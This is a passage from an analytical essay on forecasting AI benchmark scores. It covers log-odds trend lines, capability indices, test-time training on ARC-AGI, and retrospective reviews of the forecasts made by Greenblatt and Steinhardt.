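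Across several model families and three sets of mathematics and expert-level questions, the median error fell from 21 points with an ordinary scaling law to 4.3 with hints. The most striking forecast used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. That model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. The main results cover cases where some models in a family scored zero and others didn't. Ordinary scaling laws are least accurate in these cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere.

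These methods suit a lab planning its own next model. An outsider usually can't use them, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. The tests also used models from families that share a training recipe, but the next model to set a benchmark record often comes from another company with a different recipe.

### Combining many benchmarks into an index

Benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models run out of problems to fail, so each one gives a short trend. A capability index joins them into a longer one. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that every model has a single capability C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. Writing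 σ for the formula that converts log-odds back into a score,

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale if scores from other models link their tests. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

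To forecast a score on a particular benchmark, the forecaster extends the capability trend to the chosen date and puts the result into the formula. GPT-5's estimated capability is 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 4, it would score σ(4 × (2.65 − 3.0)), or 20%. A year later, the best model should have a capability of about 3.2 and score 69%. The two ends of the confidence interval give 60% and 78%.

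If capability rises at a steady rate, the log-odds of every benchmark score rise steadily too, at α times that rate. The index therefore produces the same kind of line as the ARC-AGI-2 example, with the advantage that the pace comes from dozens of benchmarks instead of two scores.

The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the ECI uses each model's best score across different test settings, so an index forecast is closer to a forecast of well-elicited performance than of a default run.

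Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, used the index in her predictions for the end of 2026. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. That score corresponded to about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, but she lowered her FrontierMath forecast to perhaps 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on the harder fourth tier, so her FrontierMath forecast was almost certainly too low.

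Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made from the index in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became the leading models. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible one for a forecast. In their data, the yearly gain roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

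A single number also hides the strengths of particular models. Claude models did better than the index implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. On average, the index explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula matches the scores used to fit it, so they don't measure how accurately it forecasts new scores.

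BenchPress, a related method presented in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), estimates a model's missing scores from its results on other benchmarks. It works in log-odds for the same reason a trend line does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that when researchers hid known scores and used BenchPress to estimate them, the median error was 6.3 points, 46% less than that of a simple baseline. The method is very useful in the weeks after a release, when a new model has results on some benchmarks but not yet on the one being forecast. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to predict the other scores as well, which adds to the error.

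### From release date to ability to score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score at a given time. The two simplest used an S-curve to predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and pick the better one, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

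The two-step version with dates works as follows. The first step is a straight line from release date to ability, fitted only to models that held the record when they came out:

ability = c × date + d.

The second step is an S-curve from ability to score, fitted to all the models:

score = σ(e × ability + f).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives another straight line in log-odds over time. It is better than a direct fit because weaker models, which give no information about the record, still help show how scores rise with ability.

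The team tested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, used the first group to predict the second, then the first two to predict the third, and so on. For record-holding models, predicting the score directly from the date had a typical error of 12.5 points. Using the date to predict Elo, and then Elo to predict the score, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using PC-1 instead of Elo reduced it to 8.2. But the extra step doesn't always help. Predicting Elo from compute, and then the score from Elo, was the worst of the six methods, with an error of almost 20 points.

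The table puts these errors beside those of the other methods.

| Method | Test | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Larger models in the same project, up to 6.7 times the computing | Below 3 (average) |
| Hinted scaling law, van Adrichem and colleagues | Largest models in a family | 4.3 (median) |
| Scores on other benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Hidden scores of existing models | 6.3 (median) |
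| Date to PC-1 to score, Pimpale and colleagues | Later record-holders | 8.2 (root mean square) |
| Date to Elo to score, Pimpale and colleagues | Later record-holders | 9.5 (root mean square) |
| Date to score, Pimpale and colleagues | Later record-holders | 12.5 (root mean square) |

The ranking mostly reflects how hard the tests were. Root mean square error also gives more weight to large misses than an average or a median does. The last three rows are the relevant ones for an outsider predicting a record, and even those are probably optimistic because some of the test periods lasted only two months.

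Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo version to predict January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. For two of the benchmarks, they gave a low forecast for a simple scaffold and a high one for the best scaffolds available.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Results by about that time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (simple scaffold), 87% (best scaffolds) | 80.0% |
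| Cybench | 55% (simple scaffold), 66% (best scaffolds) | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | above 1 |

The SWE-bench result is OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The high forecast was therefore about 7 points too optimistic, which is within the method's usual error. The 54% forecast is hard to check against company scores because it was for a basic scaffold that stopped after 50 messages.

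The other two forecasts were too low. Cotra's review of her 2025 predictions reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 32 out of 39, apparently on Cybench, which is 16 points above the high forecast. RE-Bench assigns a score of 0 to the starting code and 1 to a strong reference solution. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI systems to reach 1 around December 2026, but Cotra noted that the best ones had already passed it when she wrote her 2026 predictions. The team's 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to be much help in planning.

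The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because they left out the new reasoning models. That is a good explanation for two of the misses, but it can't explain the miss on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was lower than forecast.

### What breaks a trend line

Two points always fit a line perfectly, so the fit can't show how wrong the forecast might be. On ARC-AGI-2, a line through the October and December scores alone would have given 97% for April 2026, 12 points too high, and a failure rate of about one puzzle in 11,000 by November. A least-squares line through the first three scores gives 87% for April, which is very close, and 99.5% for November, which implies about an eighth of the actual number of unsolved puzzles. Nobody in December 2025 could have known which fit to trust, so a forecaster should widen the range to account for the difference between them.

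Adding older scores doesn't always improve the estimate. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 fixed models on questions from different years. The most recent year's score predicted the next year's about a third better than an average of all earlier years did. Because the models were fixed, the study measured the effect of changing questions rather than progress at the frontier, but it is some reason to give recent scores more weight.

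Scores near zero cause more trouble because they depend on only a few problems. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles, so o3's 3% amounts to three or four solved. If o3 had scored 2%, the line would have given 80% for April 2026, and if it had scored 4%, 63%. A difference of roughly one puzzle in May 2025 would therefore have changed the April 2026 forecast by 8 points. A score of exactly zero has no log-odds. BenchPress moves such scores slightly away from the end of the scale, but the distance is arbitrary. Treating a zero as 0.1% instead of 1% lowers its log-odds from −4.6 to −6.9 and makes any line starting there much steeper.

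A first estimate from past scores can be fragile, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. A straight line in log-odds through 0.43% in May and 7.78% in July gives 62% for September. This is close to the 62.7% that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for September under the standard setup. But if the forecaster dates the first score to April, when GPT-5.5 came out, the line gives 38%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

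An index still has this problem to some extent. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all scores on them are still on the flat lower part of the S-curve. Index forecasts for a very new benchmark are therefore likely to be too low.

At the other end of the scale, faulty problems can put 100% out of reach. OpenAI reports that a new version of MRCR, a test of finding details in long documents, corrected wrong answers in about 5% of the tasks. A perfect system would have scored only about 95% on the old version. The forecaster can allow for this by replacing the log-odds formula with

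L = ln((p − g) / (A − p)),

where A is the highest possible score and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% for questions with four options. Suppose a record has gone from 80% to 90%. Two more steps of the same size give 98% under the ordinary formula, which is impossible if 5% of the answers are wrong. With A at 95% and g at zero, they give 94.5%.

The ceiling is often unknown, but repeated scores can suggest where it is. In ARC Prize's results for June to November 2026, ten entries from three companies score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no entry scores higher. The remaining puzzles may be faulty or very hard, but the reason makes little difference to a forecast for the next few months. The slowdown on ARC-AGI-2 since April could be an early sign of a ceiling there too.

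A trend can also change because labs start training for the benchmark. While testing Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues found that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in its training and that this probably helped, but they couldn't measure by how much. Extending such a trend assumes that labs will keep training for the benchmark, and they may stop once a newer one attracts more attention.

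Developers sometimes stop publishing a benchmark score. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.2 included SWE-bench Verified, but its tables for GPT-5.5 four months later left it out and included SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test in several programming languages. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and OpenAI's April announcement can't be used to check that forecast.

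A forecaster can estimate a model's missing score on one test from its score on another if other models have scores on both. GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 50.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% and 55.6%. In log-odds, the gap between the two tests is 1.14 for GPT-5.1 and 1.16 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is 0.35 in log-odds. Adding the average gap of 1.15 gives 1.50, or about 82% on SWE-bench Verified. This estimate relies on two closely related models from one company, so it could easily be off by several points, and it can't settle a question that requires a published score.

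## Estimating what a fine-tuning team could add

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that developers will keep putting about as much work into a benchmark as before. Greenblatt's first two forecasts are about a much larger effort on a fixed model, in which three top engineers work with GPT-4o for a year and have $10 million of computing. When a score depends on effort in this way, it helps to estimate separately the chance that a capable team tries and the chance that it succeeds if it tries.

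### Will anyone try?

For a plain question such as "Will GPT-4o beat crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of next year?", the two estimates fit together like this:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success if a team tries) + P(no try) × P(success otherwise).

Greenblatt's 70% is the chance of success if the team tries. If he had thought there was a 10% chance of anyone funding such a team, and almost no chance of GPT-4o succeeding without one, his overall estimate of GPT-4o's chance of success would have been about 7%.

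Forecasters can easily neglect the chance that a team will work on a benchmark, and Greenblatt lost some play money this way. In a later comment under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he wrote that he hadn't expected OpenAI to work specifically on ARC-AGI, so he hadn't expected such a high score so soon.

Prize money and publicity are obvious signs of whether a well-funded team will attempt a benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,430 teams entered that year's competition. The organisers also knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on the puzzles, and of several large companies with internal projects. They had expected interest from academics and big labs, but were surprised that startups changed their plans for a benchmark. A forecaster in June 2024 could reasonably have given a high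 probability to some well-funded attempt. The attempt in Greenblatt's forecasts was much less likely, because it needed reinforcement-learning access to GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could grant.

The chance that at least one team succeeds also depends on the number of teams. If seven teams each had an independent 20% chance, it would be 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%. Real teams borrow each other's ideas and get stuck on the same puzzles, so the true figure would be lower.

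A single team is also unlikely to do as well as the best of a thousand. ARC Prize 2025 drew 1,455 teams to ARC-AGI-2, and its winner scored 24% at a running cost of $0.20 per puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, the runner-up scored 16.5% and the fifth-placed team 6.5%. Greenblatt's forecast therefore depends heavily on the word "top".

### Training on the test puzzle

The 2025 winners relied on test-time training, which means fine-tuning the model separately on each puzzle. MindsAI pioneered this method for ARC in 2023 but did not publish its 2024 version. The clearest public account is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at MIT (2024).

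Suppose a puzzle comes with three solved examples. The system hides the output of each example in turn and trains the model to work it out from the other two. It also rotates, flips and recolours the grids, which produces new puzzles that still follow a consistent rule. It can create as many as 250 practice problems from one puzzle. Training on them adjusts a small set of added weights, which the system uses for that puzzle alone. The system then solves several rotated and flipped copies of the test grid, undoes the rotations and flips in its answers, and submits the two most common answers.

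On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, this raised the score of the group's own fine-tuned model from 18.3% to 47.1%. That model has 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The group then applied the method to a model from Cornell and got 53.0%. Combining this with Cornell's program-writing system raised the score to 61.9%, or 62.8% in the paper's results table. The average crowd worker scores 60.2%, also with two attempts. So within five months of Greenblatt's forecast, academics with a fairly small open model had roughly matched crowd workers on the public set.

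The joint MIT and Cornell entry scored 47.5% on the unpublished puzzles in the semi-private set. This was 15 points below its public score, a larger gap than the 10 points ARC Prize allows. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also chose some of their settings using 80 of the public puzzles, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

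The technique also works on hidden puzzles. Cole and Osman (2025) of MindsAI report in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* that voting over transformed copies of each puzzle multiplied their model's score on the fully private set by 2.6, and that test-time training then tripled the improved score.

### How much gain is realistic?

Forecasters can use such results by comparing the log-odds gain a team needs with the gains other teams have made. Greenblatt's verified system scored 42% on the public set, so 42% is the starting point for his two forecasts in the table.

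| Effort | From | To | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's test-time training on its own model, public set | 18.3% | 47.1% | 1.38 |
| MIT's test-time training in place of Cornell's, on Cornell's model, public set | 39.3% | 53.0% | 0.55 |
| MindsAI, end of 2023 to November 2024, private set | 33% | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Berman's scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, semi-private set | 14% | 53.6% | 1.96 |
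| *Needed to beat crowd workers, public set* | 42% | 64.2% | 0.91 |
| *Needed to reach 85%, public set* | 42% | 85% | 2.06 |

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, got his 53.6% without any fine-tuning. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how he had Claude write Python functions, kept those that came closest to solving the examples, and used them as the basis for new ones, up to 500 per puzzle. His result shows how much a scaffold can add to a plain model. But a GPT-4o team couldn't count on a similar gain, because the 42% already relied on a heavy scaffold.

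MindsAI gained about as much in a year as a team would need to beat crowd workers, and nobody in the table had close to $10 million to spend on one model. Reaching 85% required a larger gain than any of them achieved. On this evidence, Greenblatt's 70% probability of beating crowd workers looks a bit low, and his 35% probability of reaching 85% looks about right. In June 2024, the only one of these results he had was MindsAI's starting point.

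At the end of the year, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of the competition's low-cost entries could score 81% on the private set, compared with 55.5% for the best single entry. In 2020, the best entry scored 20%, but 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one entry. A real system could score lower than that 49%, because it would also have to choose among the entries' answers. If ARC Prize calculated the 81% in the same way, it is an upper limit on what combining those entries could achieve.

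Combining methods still helps because different methods fail on different puzzles, but the benefit shrinks as the individual methods improve. Cornell's model that answers puzzles directly originally solved 42% of the puzzles that Cornell's program-writing system solved. With MIT's test-time training, the direct model solved 73.5% of them, so combining the two could add less.

### People, compute, time, access and feedback

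Greenblatt's six days of work show how much a skilled person can add. He spent around $40,000 on API calls, mostly while trying things out. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, his first prompt scored 25% and his last 30%. Revising failed programs raised the complete system's score from 37% to 50%. He estimated that, without revision, the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, while the finished system used about 8,000. His work therefore had the same effect as sampling nearly 190 times as many programs.

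He also listed things he hadn't tried. GPT-4o often misread the colours in grids larger than 12 by 12, and he thought fine-tuning it to see them would help a lot. A specific weakness that training can plausibly fix is a better reason to be optimistic about a team than a general belief that more effort will improve results.

More computing also raises scores, but slowly. Chollet and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a method like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. Greenblatt's rate of 2.4 points per doubling gives 83% for the same number, which is close to their estimate. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at several million dollars for 100 puzzles, or at least $20,000 each, which is 200 times the limit in Greenblatt's forecast. The GPT-4o team couldn't have reached 85% within that limit through extra sampling, and would have had to get most of the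 gain from training.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured the returns to training compute under controlled conditions. They trained two small models from scratch on ARC-AGI-1 and varied the amount of training before and during the test. About 20 times more test-time training improved the score in all 20 comparisons. The median gain was 6.1 points for one model and 5.4 for the other, or less than 1.5 points per doubling, and the extra training took more than ten times the GPU-hours. Tripling the training before the test was less reliable, and helped one of the models in only four of eight comparisons. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

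The 2024 competition allowed about $10 of computing per entry, while the separate leaderboard for commercial models allowed $10,000. The top scores were still close, at 55.5% and 53.6% respectively, though the comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differed. One plausible reason is that the teams with cheap systems used open models they could retrain for every puzzle, while Berman could only prompt Claude. Greenblatt's condition gave the team both kinds of advantage.

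The effect of extra time is harder to separate from everything else that changes in a year. ARC Prize 2026 kept ARC-AGI-2 and the 85% target, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $700,000 in prizes. The results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says they used open-source AI without an internet connection to beat 3,542 other teams.

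That is a gain of 3.5 in log-odds, far more than Greenblatt's team needed for 85%. But it is not a good estimate of the gain to expect from one team with one model, because the 2026 teams could switch to newer open models and build on the previous winners' published code, as the 2025 winner had built on the 2024 winner's. A GPT-4o team in 2024 would have had to work out more of the method on its own.

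Once a method is known, reaching the same score can take far less effort. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts each. Training it from scratch and generating the answers took a little over four hours on a single GPU. A 2024 forecast that beating crowd workers would cost $10 million might have been accurate at the time but many thousands of times too high two years later.

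The last input is feedback, which ARC puzzles provide unusually well. A system can run a candidate program on the solved examples and immediately check whether it fails. The result can also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that current methods can reliably automate a task if the model has the relevant knowledge and the task provides verifiable feedback of this kind. Tuning a model to write good essays would be much harder because essay quality is harder to verify.

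Systems that draw the answer grid directly lack such a check, so they can generate a correct answer without submitting it. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained one model on more transformed copies of each puzzle. At the larger training budget, this raised the share of puzzles with a correct answer among the candidates by 5 to 14 points, but the share with a correct answer among the two submitted by only 0.4 to 9 points.

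Developers also need good feedback. Over four competitions, the organisers gave teams about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. A team with a year and $10 million would check its progress constantly, so it would need fresh hidden puzzles to know whether it was still improving.

### OpenAI's attempt

The best-funded attempt on ARC-AGI-1 came from OpenAI. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, now usually called o3-preview, at two levels of effort:

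| Set | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation, 400 puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The run that scored 75.7% stayed within the leaderboard's cost limit and beat Berman's record by 22 points. The larger run passed 85% on the semi-private set and cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 easier puzzles, and gave no further details. The rules allowed this, but it was unclear how much of the score came from general reasoning and how much from practice on the format. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested a version without the ARC training.

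OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly easier ones, so ARC Prize published no official score. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

The 23-point gap between o3-preview's 75.7% and the released o3's 53% doesn't isolate the effect of training on the puzzles, because four other things changed, according to ARC Prize. The released o3 was a different model, it could process images, it had less computing available when answering, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products. Computing alone could account for a good part of the gap, since o3-preview gained 12 points from its larger run and the released model gained 12 from low to medium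 effort. The released model had probably also seen some ARC puzzles online, which would make the gap smaller than the full effect of ARC data. It might also have scored a few points higher if it had answered all 100 puzzles at medium effort instead of 93.

The true effect of the tuning could therefore be close to zero or larger than 23 points. Only OpenAI could have measured it, by training two copies of the same model, one with the ARC puzzles and one without, and testing both with the same amount of compute.

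### Did the 70% and 35% forecasts come true?

Nobody is known to have assembled the team that Greenblatt described, so strictly speaking both forecasts are void.

Greenblatt judged his predictions more favorably in light of o3's results, calling them "pretty reasonable, maybe a bit underconfident" in the same comment. On the 70% forecast, he noted that o3 already seemed to match crowd workers on the semi-private set at about $20 per puzzle. He acknowledged that the result probably depended on broader advances in reinforcement learning, but guessed that OpenAI had devoted much less to ARC-AGI specifically than three top researchers, a year and $10 million.

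He regarded the 70% forecast as roughly borne out by o3, but not the 35% one. He thought o3 would fall short of 85% even at $100 per puzzle, because the expensive run scored only just above that. He added that he should probably have given more than 35%, depending on how one counts the benefit of OpenAI's other work.

His reasoning on 85% fits the semi-private results, but the forecast was about the public set. Based on ARC Prize's token counts and the current price, the public runs cost about $22 and $1,900 per puzzle. ARC Prize's page lists $167 for the cheaper run, which doesn't match the number of tokens. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of cost, a run costing $100 per puzzle would score about 86% on the public set and 79% on the semi-private one. The standard error on 400 puzzles is nearly 2 points, so the public estimate is too close to 85% to tell whether the run would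 reach it.

The bigger problem with his reading is that o3 and GPT-4o are different models. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 works, and Chollet argued that no amount of extra computing would have got these results from GPT-4. If Chollet is right, o3's success is little evidence of what GPT-4o could do, unless three engineers could have found a comparable method within a year. The condition included reinforcement learning, so they would have been allowed to try. They also wouldn't have needed to match o3 to beat the crowd workers, since researchers at MIT and Cornell came close to doing so with a small open model.

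The later results are best treated as evidence about what the team could have done. Suppose they were three times as likely if the GPT-4o team would have beaten crowd workers as if it would have failed. The odds that it would have beaten them then rise from 7:3 to 21:3, which raises the probability from 70% to 88%. The factor of three is a guess, but the results would count against the forecast only if the factor were below one, which is hard to believe. The evidence about reaching 85% is more mixed, since only o3 came near that score in 2024. An estimate of 35% to 50% still seems reasonable for GPT-4o.

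### Does the score belong to the team or the model?

The complaint that the intelligence in Greenblatt's system was his own applies even more to a team with a year and $10 million. One reader also objected that fine-tuning GPT-4o for the puzzles would just optimise the metric and probably make the model worse at everything else.

Greenblatt agreed that solving ARC-AGI by targeted tuning wouldn't indicate general intelligence, though he doubted it would do much harm to other abilities if the team took basic precautions. But he rejected the idea that the human had done the thinking. He thought a model with examples and tools deserved credit for its work, just as people who learn engineering at school and then use design software get credit for their engineering.

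The analogy is fair for one benchmark, but engineers can usually apply what they learned to a new project. ARC Prize has evidence that a tuned system may not carry its gains over to a new task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised its score from 7.8% to 38.3% with two general settings that any customer can use. Chollet then distinguished such settings from setups made for the benchmark, which he considers off limits, in July 2026.

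Training is harder to police than a scaffold because outsiders can't see it. When Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, ARC Prize credited better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was Anthropic's first model developed after the format became public. On a private set of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with targeted training but don't prove it.

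This doesn't invalidate Greenblatt's forecasts, which are explicitly about a team using GPT-4o, but it does affect which past results a forecaster should use. Gains from targeted tuning are the right comparison for a question that allows such tuning. For a question about private or newly written problems, the MIT and Cornell system's 15-point drop on the semi-private puzzles is a better guide than its 62.8% score on the public ones.

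## Allowing for next-generation models

Greenblatt's other three forecasts allow for a change of model. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster can list its possible improvements, estimate how many points each would add, and give each a probability of arriving in time. The list also needs an "other" item, because some of the gain usually comes from methods the forecaster hasn't thought of.

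### Steinhardt's list for MATH

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) is an unusually detailed example of a forecast that allows for next-generation models. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published it in July 2022, when Minerva had just raised the record on MATH to 50.3%, and predicted what the record would be on 30 June 2023. He and his research group spent about an hour on the forecast, asking what had made Minerva good and how much more each ingredient could be improved.

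| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in points | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among solutions | 8, at most 25 | Worked, but broke the question's rules |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | 5 | No, the new record used less |
| A better-trained base model | 4 | Very likely |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | Yes, probably about 8 |
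| A larger model | 2 | Very likely |
| Cleaner web text and better tokenization | Small | Unclear |

The sizes came from Minerva's own results where possible. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, which added almost 17 points over a single try. For a smaller version of Minerva, at least one of 256 solutions was correct on 68% or more of the problems, so a perfect way of picking the right solution would have added at least 25 points over submitting the most common answer. Steinhardt found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine.

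The 4 points for a better-trained base model are estimated from the effect of model size. Google built Minerva on PaLM, a language model which was trained on too little text for its size. Steinhardt interpreted the research to mean that a properly trained model would perform about as well as a PaLM-style model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger added 7 points. If the score rises with the logarithm of size, a fourfold increase would add 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7, or about 4.5 points.

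Steinhardt's median forecast was a gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28. He assumed for these figures that some large organisation would try to improve the score, so he also needed the chance of a year without progress. He counted about 1.7 leading language-model papers a year and guessed 1.1 for major mathematics papers. If papers arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in a year is e^(−λ), which gives 18% for language-model papers and 33% for mathematics papers. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither, but a slow year for one kind of paper would probably be slow for the other, and a new paper might not report a MATH score, so he settled on 12%.

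He then compared the list with the trend. Extending the pace since March 2021 gave 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so he used 60% of that pace, which gave 71%, the same as the median from his list. He then moved slightly towards the Metaculus crowd, to a final median of 73%. He gave an 80% chance to a score between 55% and 90%, and the actual score was 69.6%.

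OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* set that record by fine-tuning GPT-4. Looking back, Steinhardt credited about 6 points to a larger and better-trained model, as his list implied. He thought another 8 or so came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. OpenAI had done this only to make the solutions easier to parse, but a similar technique had raised another model from 74% to 82% on GSM8K. Steinhardt's list included better step-by-step reasoning, though he had mostly been thinking of changes made when the model answers a question.

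He overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more text as well, which he later estimated was worth about 2 points. He also hadn't considered that the next record-holder could be worse than Minerva in some respect. OpenAI fine-tuned on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

OpenAI did achieve the biggest improvement on the list by training a second model to check solutions, which added about 10 points over majority voting, but it used training data that the question didn't allow. If that result had counted, the record would have been around 80%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance that somebody will make an improvement and the chance that it will count under the question's rules.

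### Adding probabilities and an "other" item

Steinhardt gave most of these improvements a size but no separate probability. He gave both for one improvement in his forecast for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. The record-holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics exams, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those exams made up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model combining the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points overall. He gave a 65% chance that some organisation would build one, so the expected gain is 0.65 × 6.7, or 4.4 points.

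The same can be done for MATH with some made-up probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives better selection and more mathematical text a 50% chance each, a better-trained model 70%, better reasoning 80% (at 4 points), and a larger model 50%. The expected gain is

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 13.5 points,

which gives a score of about 64%. An "other" item worth 6 points with a 50% chance raises this to 67%. If the items are independent, the standard deviation is about 6 points.

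That is probably too narrow, because one new model from a rich lab can bring several improvements at once. The sizes of the gains are also guesses, and the gains can overlap. For example, a model that reasons better makes fewer mistakes for a selection method to catch. When the starting score is already high, it is safer to add the gains in log-odds.

Old lists are a reasonable guide to the size of "other". In the MATH case, between 2 and 10 of the 19 points, or about a tenth to a half of the gain, came from something Steinhardt hadn't listed, depending on whether training on step-by-step solutions counts as foreseen. That range comes from a single case. On ARC-AGI-1, "other" accounted for most of the gain.

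### What raised the scores on ARC-AGI-1

A forecaster making a list for ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024 could easily have included a larger model, better vision, better programming and more fine-tuning. Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The table shows how OpenAI's models did on the semi-private set without an outside scaffold.

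| Date | Model | Trained to reason at length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o | No | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 18% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | about 10% |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | Yes | 53% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Yes | 70.2% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | 90.5% |

The GPT-4.5 row is the most informative because that model was much larger than GPT-4o. The difference between their scores, about 5 points, shows roughly how much scale alone could add. ARC Prize noted that ordinary models using a single chain of reasoning tended to stop at around 30%, and that simply scaling up earlier models didn't easily explain o3's result.

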